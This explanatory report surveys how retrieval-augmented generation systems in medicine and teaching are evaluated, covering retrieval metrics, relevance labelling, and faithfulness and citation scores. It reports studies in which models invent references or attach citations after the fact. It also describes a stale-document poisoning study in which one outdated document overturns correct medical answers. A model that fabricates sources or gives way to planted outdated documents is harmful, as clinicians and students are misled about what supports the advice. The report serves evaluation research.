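# Evaluating retrieval-augmented generation in healthcare and education: methods, quality metrics and their limits

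## What retrieval-augmented generation is and what can be measured in it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model and a document collection. A search program finds passages in the collection that seem relevant to the user's question and adds them to the language model's input, and the model uses them to write an answer. The collection, or corpus, might hold a hospital's prescribing guidelines, a patient's records, or the textbook and lecture recordings of a university course. Developers in medicine took up the method because a language model's knowledge is limited to its training data and because models sometimes produce fluent but false statements. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025), a review of 70 studies, gives the example of a new COVID-19 variant. A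 model that finished training before the variant appeared has no information about it, but can describe its symptoms if recent articles are added to the input.

Evaluators can score many of the things a retrieval-augmented generation system produces, but a good score on one of them is not enough to show that the system is fit for professional use. Fitness for professional use means there is evidence that the system helps its intended users do a stated task safely in their real working conditions. How much a score supports that conclusion depends on which part of the system it covers.

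### From documents to a cited answer

Suppose a hospital doctor asks what dose of enoxaparin to give a patient with severe kidney disease. Enoxaparin is a blood thinner that the kidneys clear, so at the usual dose it can build up and cause bleeding. A chemical engineering student, meanwhile, asks why last week's lecture used fugacity, a corrected pressure for gases that do not behave ideally, when earlier lectures used plain pressure. A retrieval-augmented generation system would put both questions through much the same pipeline.

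The choice of documents can cause failures before the pipeline starts. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) bases its list on three systems, including a tutor for a 200-student unit at Deakin University in Australia and a question-answering system for biomedical papers. The first failure on the list is missing content. If nobody recorded the lecture, the system should reply that it has no answer, but it may still answer confidently when the question is close to the course material. The doctor's corpus may hold an answer that is wrong for this hospital. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that guidelines can go out of date in the years between revisions, and that approved drug lists and diagnostic thresholds often differ between countries.

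The first processing step splits each document into passages, often of a few hundred words. Very short passages leave some questions unanswerable, and very long ones bring in irrelevant text. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes two common remedies: letting neighbouring passages overlap, or searching with short passages and then returning the longer stretch around each. Both methods can still split a dosing table. If the column headings and the rows end up in different passages, the passage with the enoxaparin doses no longer shows which dose is for patients with failing kidneys. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation for Health Documents* (2025) reports that its splitting method ignored the structure of tables, especially large ones, and that the system extracted their contents wrongly. The study then removed questions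 about tables, figures and subheadings from its main evaluation set, so those results don't show how the system would handle a dosing table.

In *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* (2025), Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic compared four pipelines that differed only in how they prepared the passages. They asked each one 30 questions about recovery from nose surgery. Accuracy, as judged by two doctors, was 50% with passages of roughly fixed length and 87% with passages divided where the topic changed. The better method also added a short machine-written heading to every passage, so the boundaries may not account for the whole gain. The test also used only one reference text and a model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, that is now several generations old. Still, such a large difference with the same language model suggests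 that passage preparation matters considerably. In pilot runs, capping passages below 300 words separated instructions from their timing and safety qualifiers.

For the student's lecture, software must first turn speech into text. *Stan* (Furst and Venkateshwaran, 2026) describes an assistant for a thermodynamics course at the University of Delaware. On the first run, the transcription software consistently wrote "fugacity" as "GASB". It also turned the Antoine equation, a standard formula for vapour pressure, into the "Anaconda equation", and in one lecture it wrote "Elizabeth" 37 times in a row over about 50 seconds of audio. Giving the software a list of course terms in advance fixed the fugacity error.

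The next step is indexing. An embedding model usually converts each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and a database stores the results. A passage about "GASB" will probably get a list unlike that of any question about fugacity, so the student will never see it. Stan avoids part of this risk by matching questions against the textbook's back-of-book index, which has about 1,500 entries chosen by the book's author. Developers also attach labels such as date, country or course during indexing. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes a tutor, CourseChat, that keeps six course offerings in separate collections so that a student in one course never gets an answer from the materials of another.

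When a user asks a question, the system converts it in the same way and fetches the closest passages, perhaps five or sixteen. Many systems rewrite the question first. A CourseChat user who has just read an explanation of net present value may type "Can you show me that with numbers?", and a search on those words alone would find nothing useful. Keyword search, the older alternative, is attractive where a drug name must match exactly. *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains* (Miao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers 67 studies, of which 33 used embeddings, 16 combined several kinds of search and 6 used keywords. With any method, the right passage can rank too low to be fetched. If four passages on enoxaparin's general uses and one on its standard dose rank above the kidney table, a system that fetches five will leave out the information the doctor needs.

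Some systems add a reranking step, in which a second model reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. Miao and colleagues found that this was the most common technique for preparing passages before the answer is generated. A reranker can move the kidney table up from a low position. A system may also discard passages that score below a relevance threshold, and Shapiro and Lindemann list filters that reject useful passages among the causes of poor answers.

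The language model then writes the answer. It can overlook a fact in its input. In the experience of Barnett and colleagues, this happens most often when the surrounding passages are noisy or contradict each other. Given both the standard and the reduced dose, a model may report only the standard dose. It may give the student an accurate textbook definition of fugacity that is unrelated to what the lecturer was doing.

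Last, the model attaches citations, which may not come from the search. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts examine each stage of a conventional system on 200 medical questions. Of the references that GPT-4o gave, 11.1% matched no retrieved passage, compared with 34.5% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers checked a subset of these unmatched references by hand, they could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well invent fewer references, but the references still need to be checked.

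When the system gives a doctor the wrong dose, the doctor sees only the final answer. The fault may lie in the guideline, the split table, the search, the filter or the model, and the final answer gets the same score in every case. Shapiro and Lindemann point out that a larger language model would fix only some of these faults.

### Five qualities and how they come apart

Evaluators therefore score several qualities, each of which rests on a different comparison.

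| Quality | Question for the evaluator | What the evaluator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the passage contain information needed to answer the question? | Passage and question |
| Faithfulness | How far do the retrieved passages support the claims in the answer, whether or not those passages are right? | Answer and retrieved passages |
| Factuality | Is the claim correct by an outside standard, whatever the search returned? | Claim and outside standard |
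| Completeness | What share of the information essential to a good answer does the answer contain? | Answer and list of essential facts |
| Citation correctness | Does the cited source exist, and does it support the claim that cites it? | Citation, source and claim |

To be relevant in this sense, a passage must help answer the question, not just resemble it. A passage on the history of enoxaparin resembles the doctor's question but doesn't help answer it. Kim and colleagues judged relevance using must-have statements, which are single facts essential to an adequate answer. They derived 1,924 of them from expert answers to their 200 questions, and a passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one. Evaluators can also score an answer's completeness by counting how many of these statements appear in it.

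An answer can be faithful to its source but factually wrong if the source is out of date. Doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but official guidance has since moved away from this. A system that retrieves the old guideline, repeats its advice and cites it would score perfectly on faithfulness and citation correctness, even though the advice is wrong. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how readily this happens, using 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They looked only at questions that a model answered correctly without any documents, and then supplied one outdated document. In their comparison of prompts, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt also told the models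 to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Stronger models are also susceptible; in a stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had right on its own.

Putting dates on the documents helped little. Once the researchers explicitly stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases. An instruction to stick to the supplied documents, which developers add to raise faithfulness, can therefore lower factuality if nobody keeps the corpus up to date.

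The opposite case is a correct answer with no retrieved support. For example, the search returns nothing useful on kidney disease, but the model supplies the right enoxaparin dose from its training. Such an answer would get a perfect score for factuality and zero for faithfulness. This is common, and in the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o's answers still contained 56.4% of the must-have statements for which the search had found no supporting passage. An evaluator who looked only at the answers might credit the retrieval system with knowledge the model already had.

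A true claim can also carry the wrong citation. For example, the dose is right and the model had the right table in its input, but the reference points to a paper on enoxaparin in pregnancy. Among GPT-4o's statements that cited an irrelevant passage, 95.2% were factual, compared with 97.1% of those that cited a relevant one. Not all of the citations to irrelevant passages were wrong, because a passage can support a side remark without supporting any must-have statement. For GPT-4o, a statement's truth gave very little indication of whether the passage it cited was relevant. The gap was wider for Llama-3.1-8B, at 85.3% compared with 94.0%.

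A correct citation may still mislead readers about where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates this with the capital of Germany. A model that learned the answer in training can write it down and then cite any document that agrees. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) estimate that roughly one in seven citations are added after the fact in this way on questions based on Wikipedia. This does not harm a reader who only wants to confirm a dose, but it matters more to someone who takes the citation as evidence that the system will follow the document when the document changes.

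An answer can be faithful, factual and correctly cited but still incomplete. For example, "Reduce the dose in severe kidney disease", with a sound reference, does not tell the doctor how much to reduce it.

### What clinicians and students need from an answer

The doctor needs the number and a way to check it. Kim and colleagues note that health professionals routinely turn to authoritative sources when a case is uncertain or the stakes are high, because they have to account for their decisions. For the doctor, an answer that scores higher on any of the five qualities is better, other things equal.

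A complete, faithful and well-cited solution to a homework problem may not help a student, who may copy it and learn nothing. Barnett and colleagues observed that a teacher may want students to receive educational content along with the answer. In CourseChat's quiz mode, a student can ask for a hint that reveals neither the answer nor the supporting excerpt from the textbook. By the definitions above, this hint is incomplete and lacks a citation, even though it works as its designers intended.

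How much help is best remains an open question. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a study of students learning mathematical proof with an AI assistant, found negative associations with answer-seeking, though students who are already struggling may ask for more answers. It calls for a randomised comparison of answers, hints and feedback on students' own attempts, followed by a test without AI. Hints also have limits. In a trial of Google's tutoring model LearnLM in UK classrooms, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the human tutors supervising the model often had to step in because it kept asking questions after the student had lost patience. Many student questions also need only a plain reply. A student who asks which lecture introduced fugacity should get the date, and Stan's designers currently aim only for this kind of pointing and summarising.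 An evaluator of a course assistant has to decide what a good response to each question would be before any of the five scores means much.

### The 157-study review

Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, give the broadest count of what researchers measure in retrieval-augmented generation for healthcare. Their paper is a scoping review, which maps how a field works and does not pool results into an overall effect. The team registered a protocol in advance and, on May 14, 2026, searched six databases for English-language records from January 2024 onwards: PubMed, Web of Science, IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and the preprint servers arXiv and medRxiv. Two reviewers screened the records independently, one then extracted the data and the other checked every entry, and a third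 settled disagreements. The review included 157 studies.

Authors use words such as "grounding", "faithfulness" and "hallucination" loosely, so the reviewers classified each study by the procedure it described rather than the terms it used. A study whose system showed citations counted as evaluating them only if someone had checked whether the sources supported the text. Of the 157 studies, 47 assessed retrieval separately from the final answer, 41 assessed whether the retrieved evidence supported the output, and 12 assessed whether citations were correct. Most of the 157 studies tested their systems only offline, with no user acting on the answers.

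These counts, which later sections also use, are good evidence of how researchers usually evaluate retrieval systems, but not of how well the systems perform. For example, 110 of 157 studies report no separate measure of retrieval, so the omission is common across the field. The reviewers did not appraise study quality, which is normal for a scoping review, so the 80,482 expert judgements that Kim and colleagues collected count as one study, just as a small pilot does. A check that a team carried out but never wrote up counts as absent, which lowers the share of studies credited with that check. However, the search terms included words for evaluation, and a study had to report at least one evaluation to qualify, so the shares are probably higher than they would be for medical RAG as a whole. The counts also exclude all classroom systems and any products that hospitals bought and tested without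 publishing the results. The earlier review by Miao and colleagues is not independent confirmation, since all five of its authors also worked on this one.

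## Scoring the passages that are retrieved

To score retrieval on its own, an evaluator runs the search on a set of test questions without generating answers. The search returns a ranked list of passages for each question, and the evaluator compares the list with labels that mark which passages are relevant. Most of the measures come from search engine research and predate today's language models.

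### One question, six measures

For the doctor's question about enoxaparin in severe kidney disease, experts might decide that an adequate answer must include five facts: that the drug builds up when the kidneys fail, that the build-up can cause bleeding, the level of kidney function at which the dose changes, the reduced dose for treating a clot, and the reduced dose for preventing one.

The system fetches four passages. The passage at rank 1 explains the build-up, and the one at rank 3 explains the bleeding risk. Those at ranks 2 and 4 cover the drug's general uses and its standard dose, so they support none of the five statements. The hospital's kidney dosing table contains the other three statements, but it ranks too low for the system to fetch. The search has therefore found two of the three relevant passages in the corpus.

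| Measure | Formula for the top k passages | Result with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at k | Relevant passages in the top k ÷ k | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |
| Recall at k | Relevant passages in the top k ÷ all relevant passages in the corpus | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 ÷ rank of the first relevant passage (0 if the top k has none) | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) at k | Discounted gain of the list ÷ discounted gain of the best possible list | 1.5 ÷ 2.13 = 0.70 |
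| Miss at k | 1 if the top k has no relevant passage, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Coverage at k | Must-have statements that the top k support ÷ all must-have statements | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 |

The evaluator averages each result over all test questions. The average of the reciprocal ranks is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), and the average of the misses is the miss rate. The formulas for recall and MRR come from *Benchmarking of Retrieval Augmented Generation* by Knollmeyer, Caymazer and colleagues, while the miss rate and coverage follow Kim and colleagues.

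Discounted gain needs one more step. Each passage has a relevance grade g, and a passage at rank m adds less to the total the further down the list it stands:

Discounted gain at k = sum, over ranks m = 1 to k, of (2^g − 1) ÷ log₂(m + 1)

If relevant passages have grade 1 and all others grade 0, the passage at rank 1 adds 1 and the passage at rank 3 adds 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The best possible list would put all three relevant passages first and reach 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, so the system scores 1.5 / 2.13 = 0.70. The advantage of this measure is that it allows finer grades. If the experts give the dosing table grade 2 because it holds three of the five statements, the best possible total rises to 4.13 and the system's score falls to 0.36.

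The doctor asked for a dose, and none of the four passages contains the right one. The search still gets a perfect reciprocal rank and no miss, because both measures require only one relevant passage. Coverage comes closest to measuring what the doctor needs, but it gives every statement the same weight. A search that found only the two reduced doses would also have a coverage of 0.4, though the doctor would much prefer it.

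Increasing k, the number of passages fetched, can only raise recall and coverage, but it usually lowers precision. Precision also has a ceiling, which depends on how many relevant passages exist for the question. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a page from a standard textbook, gives the example of a question with eight relevant documents, where even a perfect search has a precision of only 0.4 at k = 20. For the enoxaparin question, with three relevant passages, the ceiling at k = 16 is 0.19. A low average precision may therefore mean that the search is poor or that the corpus holds few relevant passages per question.

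### Who decides that a passage is relevant

All six results depend on the labels, and the most careful way to make these is to have experts read the passages. For Kim and colleagues' study, nine medical students compared each of the 16 passages retrieved for a question with every must-have statement for that question. They marked each statement as fully supported, partially supported or unsupported by the passage, making 30,784 judgements in total. A passage counted as relevant even if it only partially supported a statement, which makes the scores somewhat generous. When different annotators repeated a sample of the judgements, agreement was 0.757 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

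Choosing the statements for the list takes judgement, and finding a fact that isn't on the list doesn't raise a search's score. For the 100 patient questions, physicians had already marked the essential facts. For the 100 exam-style questions, GPT-4o selected them from expert explanations. A medical student who checked 293 statements agreed with GPT-4o on 80.9% of them.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, splits each broad question into sub-questions and grades passages by how many they answer. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the five-point scale. A passage gets 0 if it is unrelated, 1 if it is related but unspecific, 2 if it answers one sub-question, 3 if it answers two or three, and 4 if it answers four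 or more.

Another method takes less work. A person or program writes test questions from reference documents and records which passage each answer came from. A retrieved passage counts as relevant if it matches that record. *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?*, a survey of 63 papers, calls this the simplest approach (Brehme, Ströhle and Breu, 2025). Its weakness is that the same fact may also appear in passages that nobody recorded.

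The third option is a language-model judge, a language model that grades another system's output. It can label thousands of passages without expert time, but its individual labels are less dependable. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tested this with rerankers. On TREC's 2022 test set, the highest agreement between such a judge and the human assessors was 0.425 on Cohen's kappa, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Yet the judges' labels ranked competing search systems in nearly the same order as the human labels did, with a rank correlation of up to 0.94.

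Similarly, replacing one human judge with another can change the scores considerably but seldom changes which system scores higher, according to Stanford NLP's *Assessing relevance*. Labels of this quality are good enough for a developer choosing between two search methods. They are less reliable for a hospital that wants to know how often the search will fail to find a dose, because that estimate depends on the scores themselves.

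Some automatic scores also don't measure what their names suggest. Knollmeyer and colleagues describe a context relevance score in which a language model copies out the useful sentences from the retrieved text. The score is the share of all sentences that it copied, so a relevant passage with a lot of background text scores poorly. Context recall, another common score, is usually the share of a reference answer's claims that the retrieved passages support, which is closer to coverage than to recall. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) left context recall out of all its analyses because a GPT-5.1 judge's results were systematically unreliable.

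### Relevant passages without a label

Recall requires a count of every relevant passage in the corpus, and no one can read millions of passages to get it. TREC has traditionally used pooling, in which assessors read only the top passages from several search systems and treat everything else as irrelevant. *Re:CAP* (2026) notes that this favours the systems that contributed to the pool.

Missing labels can make measured recall too high or too low. Suppose the corpus holds six relevant passages on enoxaparin and the kidneys, but only three are labelled. A search that finds two of the labelled passages has a measured recall of 0.67, but its true recall is 0.33. A search that finds two of the unlabelled passages has the same true recall, but its measured recall is zero.

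Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, measured how much this matters. One of their test questions asks why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The search returned a passage explaining that the meter relies on an enzyme specific to glucose. That answers the question, but the benchmark had labelled the passage irrelevant, even though the document it had labelled relevant contained the same words.

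One study ran four search methods on 858 questions and examined the cases where none of the top five passages was labelled as relevant. These cases all count as misses under the labels, but a language-model judge found that the passages contained the answer in 28% of them for the weakest search method and 72% for the strongest. Incomplete labels penalise better search methods more, because those methods find more of the good passages that the labellers overlooked.

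For the strongest search, 18.4% of questions had no labelled passage in the top five, but only 4.9% had no full or partial answer there. If partial answers count as failures, the labels overstated the failure rate by no more than 30%.

A lenient judge could have produced these results, so the researchers checked them in other ways. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered 62–67% of the questions correctly from passages that the judge had accepted but that were not labelled relevant, compared with 1% without any passages. The benchmark probably contributed to the size of the effect, because its corpus includes documents that its makers collected as near misses for each question. On a second benchmark, which had human-made labels and no such documents, the labels also became less accurate as the search improved, but by less.

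Coverage avoids part of this problem. Its denominator is a list of facts, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how many relevant passages the corpus holds, and experts can credit a fact no matter which retrieved passage contains it. But they must read new passages each time a developer changes the search.

### Passage length and the choice of corpus

Precision depends on how documents are split into passages. In the enoxaparin example, suppose the passages at ranks 1 and 2 are neighbours in one document and those at ranks 3 and 4 are neighbours in another. Doubling the passage length would join each pair. The search would then return two long passages with the same text as before, and each would support one must-have statement. Precision would rise from 0.5 to 1, while coverage would stay at 0.4.

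Changing the passage length can also invalidate the labels, because a label attached to an old passage may not fit any of the new ones. TREC deals with this by fixing the passages in advance. Upadhyay and colleagues required every participant to link its evidence to the same set of numbered segments. This makes the scores comparable, but the competition cannot show which passage length works best. General evaluation software seldom tests passage length either. Mehta, Ojo and Curry compared seven evaluation frameworks in *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system* and found none that tests indexing.

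The corpus affects the scores just as much. Kim and colleagues searched a collection that included 23.9 million PubMed articles and 29.9 million Wikipedia passages. In a collection that size, four papers may all explain that enoxaparin builds up when the kidneys fail. A search that returned those four would have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.2. A hospital's prescribing guide might explain the build-up once, on the same page as the dosing table. The same search program could score lower on precision and higher on coverage when searching that guide.

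The choice of corpus also affects the accuracy of the answers. When Kim and colleagues tested an improved version of their system with different corpora, only the combined collection raised accuracy for both models on every type of question. Accuracy on a set of difficult published cases fell when the system used Wikipedia alone or medical reference works alone.

Two studies that each report a precision of 0.6 may therefore differ greatly in search quality. To compare them, a reader needs to know at least the corpus, the passage length, the value of k and the labelling method. Zhao and colleagues found that healthcare studies vary widely in how they report the knowledge source, the indexing unit and the type of search.

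### How often healthcare studies test retrieval

Most healthcare studies do not score retrieval separately. In the review by Zhao and colleagues, 47 of 157 did, and the rest assessed only the final output or offered a few examples. Of the 47, 32 reported some form of recall, 23 precision, 8 MRR and 6 nDCG. Some used context precision or context recall from automatic software, so studies that report "recall" may not have measured the same thing. Where experts have examined retrieval closely, as Kim and colleagues did, they have found that most of the passages given to the model were irrelevant, so failing to score retrieval is a serious omission.

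Graph-based systems have an additional stage to test. They store knowledge as a network, in which "enoxaparin" and "severe kidney disease" might be two points joined by a link about dosing. The search follows the links and returns a path or a section of the network, which the language model uses to write its answer. All 27 graph-based studies in the review evaluated the final output, 11 also evaluated intermediate results such as the retrieved paths, and 6 evaluated the graph itself.

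Developers often choose graphs so that users can trace an answer back along the links, but measuring the accuracy of final answers does not test whether users can do this. Even a good search can return errors that are already in the graph. If the software that built the graph linked the standard enoxaparin dose to severe kidney disease, the search could follow the right path and still return the wrong dose. Zhao and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory because they are based on only 27 studies.

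### The case for testing only the final answer

A team with limited time might reasonably skip scoring retrieval and test only the answers, because the doctor acts on the answer and may never look at the ranked list. Retrieval scores are also an imperfect guide to answer quality. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, gave six language models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. The irrelevant passages were weakly distracting in one condition and strongly distracting in the other, meaning that a model shown only one of the strong distractors would usually try to answer from it. Precision, recall, MRR and nDCG were the same in both conditions, but accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower with the strong distractors.

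The discount for rank is also questionable, because a language model takes in all the passages together. It makes sense for people, who read from the top of a list and stop. On a set of biomedical questions, the correlation between nDCG and answer quality ranged from 0.62 to 0.75 across six models. Precision, which ignores order, correlated slightly better for every model. These correlations may overstate how well both measures predict answer quality, because the researchers counted an answer as correct only if the model had received at least one relevant passage. The models were also small or are now dated, and irrelevant passages may harm newer models' answers less.

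These results are a good reason to test final answers, but the retrieved passages need to be scored too, because a final score doesn't show whether the errors come from the search or the model. Suppose Hospital A and Hospital B each test a system on 100 questions, and both systems get 70 right. At Hospital A, the search finds the necessary evidence for 72 questions, and the model answers 70 of those correctly. At Hospital B, the search finds the evidence for 95 questions, but the model misreads it in 25 cases. Hospital A needs a better search, while Hospital B needs a better model or a clearer prompt.

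Because a model can also answer from its training, the score for its answers might barely change if retrieval stopped working. The fault would show up only on questions about a hospital's own protocols or recent changes in guidance, where retrieval matters most.

A system's accuracy can improve even if its retrieval does not become more reliable. Kim and colleagues revised their system to rewrite search queries and filter out irrelevant passages, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on 45 published clinical cases rose from 64.4% to 71.1%. Experts checked retrieval in 27 of the cases. Coverage improved from 33.6% to 41.1%, but the number of cases with no relevant passage among the top eight went from five to six. The samples are too small to settle any of these differences, but a team that saw only the gain in accuracy might have assumed that fewer cases lacked a relevant passage.

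Evaluators can separate retrieval from generation and still test the final answer. In one of the TREC tasks that Upadhyay and colleagues describe, every participant's model writes from the same ranked list of passages, while in another each participant runs its own search. A hospital could do something similar by having staff pick the right passages by hand and give them to the model. If the remaining questions were no harder than the others, Hospital A's score would rise from 70% to about 97%, and Hospital B's only to about 74%.

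## Scoring whether an answer is supported by its sources

A model that receives the right passages can still add claims that appear in none of them. Evaluators find these claims by comparing the answer with the retrieved passages. A single rating for the whole answer can hide one unsupported claim among several supported ones. In a review of 157 healthcare studies by Zhao and colleagues, 116 reported no check of whether the evidence supported the output. Of the other 41, only 22 checked it in detail, such as by individual claim or citation.

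### The Ragas faithfulness score

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, set out a procedure that developers now use widely. They designed it for teams that have no reference answers, meaning model answers prepared in advance as a standard. The faithfulness score takes three steps:

1. A language model receives the question and the answer, and rewrites each sentence of the answer as one or more short claims.
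2. A language-model judge receives the claims and the retrieved passages. For each claim it writes a brief explanation and then a verdict, yes or no, on whether the passages support it.
3. The software divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

In the enoxaparin example, the search returned passages on the drug's general uses, standard dose, build-up and bleeding risk, but missed the kidney dosing table. Suppose the model's answer makes five claims: enoxaparin treats and prevents clots, its standard dose is a certain amount, it builds up when the kidneys fail, this build-up can cause bleeding, and patients with severe kidney disease should get a certain reduced dose. The passages support the first four claims but not the reduced dose, which the model took from its training or made up, so faithfulness is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.

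The reduced dose is the only thing the doctor asked for. Another answer might take the correct dose from the table and add an unsupported claim that the drug comes in prefilled syringes. If its other three claims had support, it would also score 0.8. The formula gives every claim the same weight, so an answer that might cause a serious bleed can get the same score as one with a harmless aside.

Equal weighting also rewards the wrong changes. If the model left out the reduced dose, the first answer would score 1. If it kept the unsupported dose and added five more supported facts about blood clots, the score would rise to 0.9. Averaging across answers hides the problem further. Suppose 100 answers contain five claims each and have an average faithfulness of 0.95. Of the 500 claims, 25 are unsupported, and these could all be side remarks or all be doses. To tell which, experts have to mark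 the claims that could cause harm, and the evaluator has to report separately which of those are unsupported.

The score also depends on how the software splits the answer into claims. If it treated the build-up and the bleeding risk as one claim, the same answer would score 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Whether the judge checks a claim against all the documents together or one at a time can also change the score. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) describes an implementation that checks them one at a time, because the judge could not process them all together. A claim that a particular patient needs the reduced dose might depend on both a blood test in the patient's record and a threshold in the guideline. This method would count that claim as unsupported because neither document supports it alone.

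Es and colleagues tested Ragas on 50 questions about recent events described in Wikipedia. For each question, two people chose the more faithful of two answers, one that ChatGPT had written with the relevant text and one without it. Ragas matched the human choice in 95% of cases, compared with 72% when the researchers simply asked ChatGPT to rate each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 10. Splitting the answer into claims therefore seems to help. But the test included no clinical material, and it is much easier to tell which answer was written with the source text than to find one unsupported dose in an otherwise faithful answer.

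### Answer relevancy, context precision and context recall

Ragas has grown since 2023. *ragR* (2026), which describes a version for the programming language R, treats four scores as the core set.

| Score | What the software calculates | Does it need a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Share of the answer's claims that the retrieved passages support | No |
| Answer relevancy | Average similarity between the user's question and questions that a model writes from the answer | No |
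| Context precision | Average of the precision at each rank that holds a useful passage | Yes, though a variant uses the system's own answer instead |
| Context recall | Share of the reference answer's claims that the retrieved passages support | Yes |

For answer relevancy, a language model reads only the answer and writes several questions the answer might be responding to. The software uses an embedding model to measure how similar each question is to the user's, then averages the results. An answer about enoxaparin's history would lead to questions unlike the doctor's and would score low. An answer with the wrong reduced dose would lead to almost the same questions as one with the right dose, so both would score high. Es and colleagues state that the score does not account for factuality. The score is also poorly suited to refusals. After a failed search, the best response would be to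 say that the system could not find the dose in the hospital's documents, but this could well score lower than an invented dose.

For context precision, a language-model judge compares each retrieved passage with the reference answer and marks it as useful or not. Ragas' *Context Precision*, a page of the software's documentation, gives the formula:

Context precision = sum of the precision at each rank that holds a useful passage ÷ number of useful passages retrieved

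The useful passages in the enoxaparin example are at ranks 1 and 3. Precision is 1 at rank 1 and 2/3 at rank 3, so context precision is (1 + 0.67) ÷ 2 = 0.83, compared with 0.5 for ordinary precision at four. The missing dosing table doesn't lower context precision, because the formula includes only passages the search returned.

The variant without a reference answer, called context utilization, marks a passage as useful if it helped produce the answer the system gave, so it can credit the wrong passage. If the model told the doctor to give the standard dose, the passage containing that dose would count as useful.

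Context recall does reveal the gap, but it always requires a reference, according to Ragas' *Context Recall*. If the five must-have statements are the reference, the passages support two of them, so context recall is 0.4, the same as coverage. A team using only the scores that need no reference would see a faithfulness of 0.8 and probably a high answer relevancy, and would have little sign that the search had missed the one page the doctor needed.

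### What ARES, RAGChecker and ASTRID add

ARES, another evaluation framework, adds a small set of human-labelled examples to the language-model judge. *ARES* (2023) reports a test of faithfulness scoring on two public datasets, with 200 labelled examples for each. On the first, a set of conversations based on Wikipedia, ARES estimated that 47.8% of answers were faithful, against a true figure of 45.8%, but its judge was right about only 62.5% of individual answers. On the second, based on news articles, the estimate was 83.5% against a true 85.9%, and the judge was right 84% of the time. A hospital could use such estimates to compare two systems, but on the first dataset the judge's verdicts on individual answers were not much better than chance.

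Like Ragas, RAGChecker splits answers into claims. It then separates retrieval failures from generation failures, which helps developers find the cause of an error. *Generating and Evaluating an Automated Dutch Clinical QA Benchmark* (Straathof, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared both tools with one general practitioner's grades on questions drawn from Dutch primary care guidelines. RAGChecker marked down safe answers that paraphrased the guideline or gave conditional advice. Ragas overestimated safety and missed dangerous errors, such as recommending a treatment that the case had explicitly described as failing.

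Straathof attributes this to literal word overlap, but the faithfulness procedure that Es and colleagues describe relies on a model's verdicts rather than counting shared words. Another possible reason is that a guideline can support the claim by recommending a treatment in general, even though the patient's history rules it out. One doctor's grades can't show how common such errors are, but a faithfulness score is unlikely to catch them because it compares the answer only with the passages.

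*ASTRID* (He, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) adapts faithfulness to clinical conversation and adds a score for correct refusal. The work started from an automated telephone assistant that calls patients after cataract surgery. The researchers collected 102 different questions from 120 patients at two UK hospitals, including some that the speech software had garbled. Three language models answered the questions using a knowledge base that the researchers had prepared with two eye surgeons.

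The usual faithfulness score worked badly on these conversations. It penalised follow-up questions and expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry to hear that", because no passage supports them. It also builds its claims from the patient's question as well as the answer, so it can attribute the patient's mistaken belief to the system. ASTRID's conversational faithfulness therefore first discards sentences that contain no information, then calculates the share of the remaining sentences that the passages support. In tests by He and colleagues, it predicted people's judgements of faithfulness better than the older definition did.

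Conversational faithfulness is 1 by definition when an answer has no informative sentences, so a system that offered only sympathy would get a perfect score. Refusal accuracy covers part of this gap by measuring whether the system declines to answer when it has no relevant information or the question is outside its remit. The remit depends on the setting. An assistant on a routine call about cataract surgery should not try to answer a patient's question about stomach cramps and vomiting, but after bowel surgery the same question would be urgent and a refusal could be dangerous.

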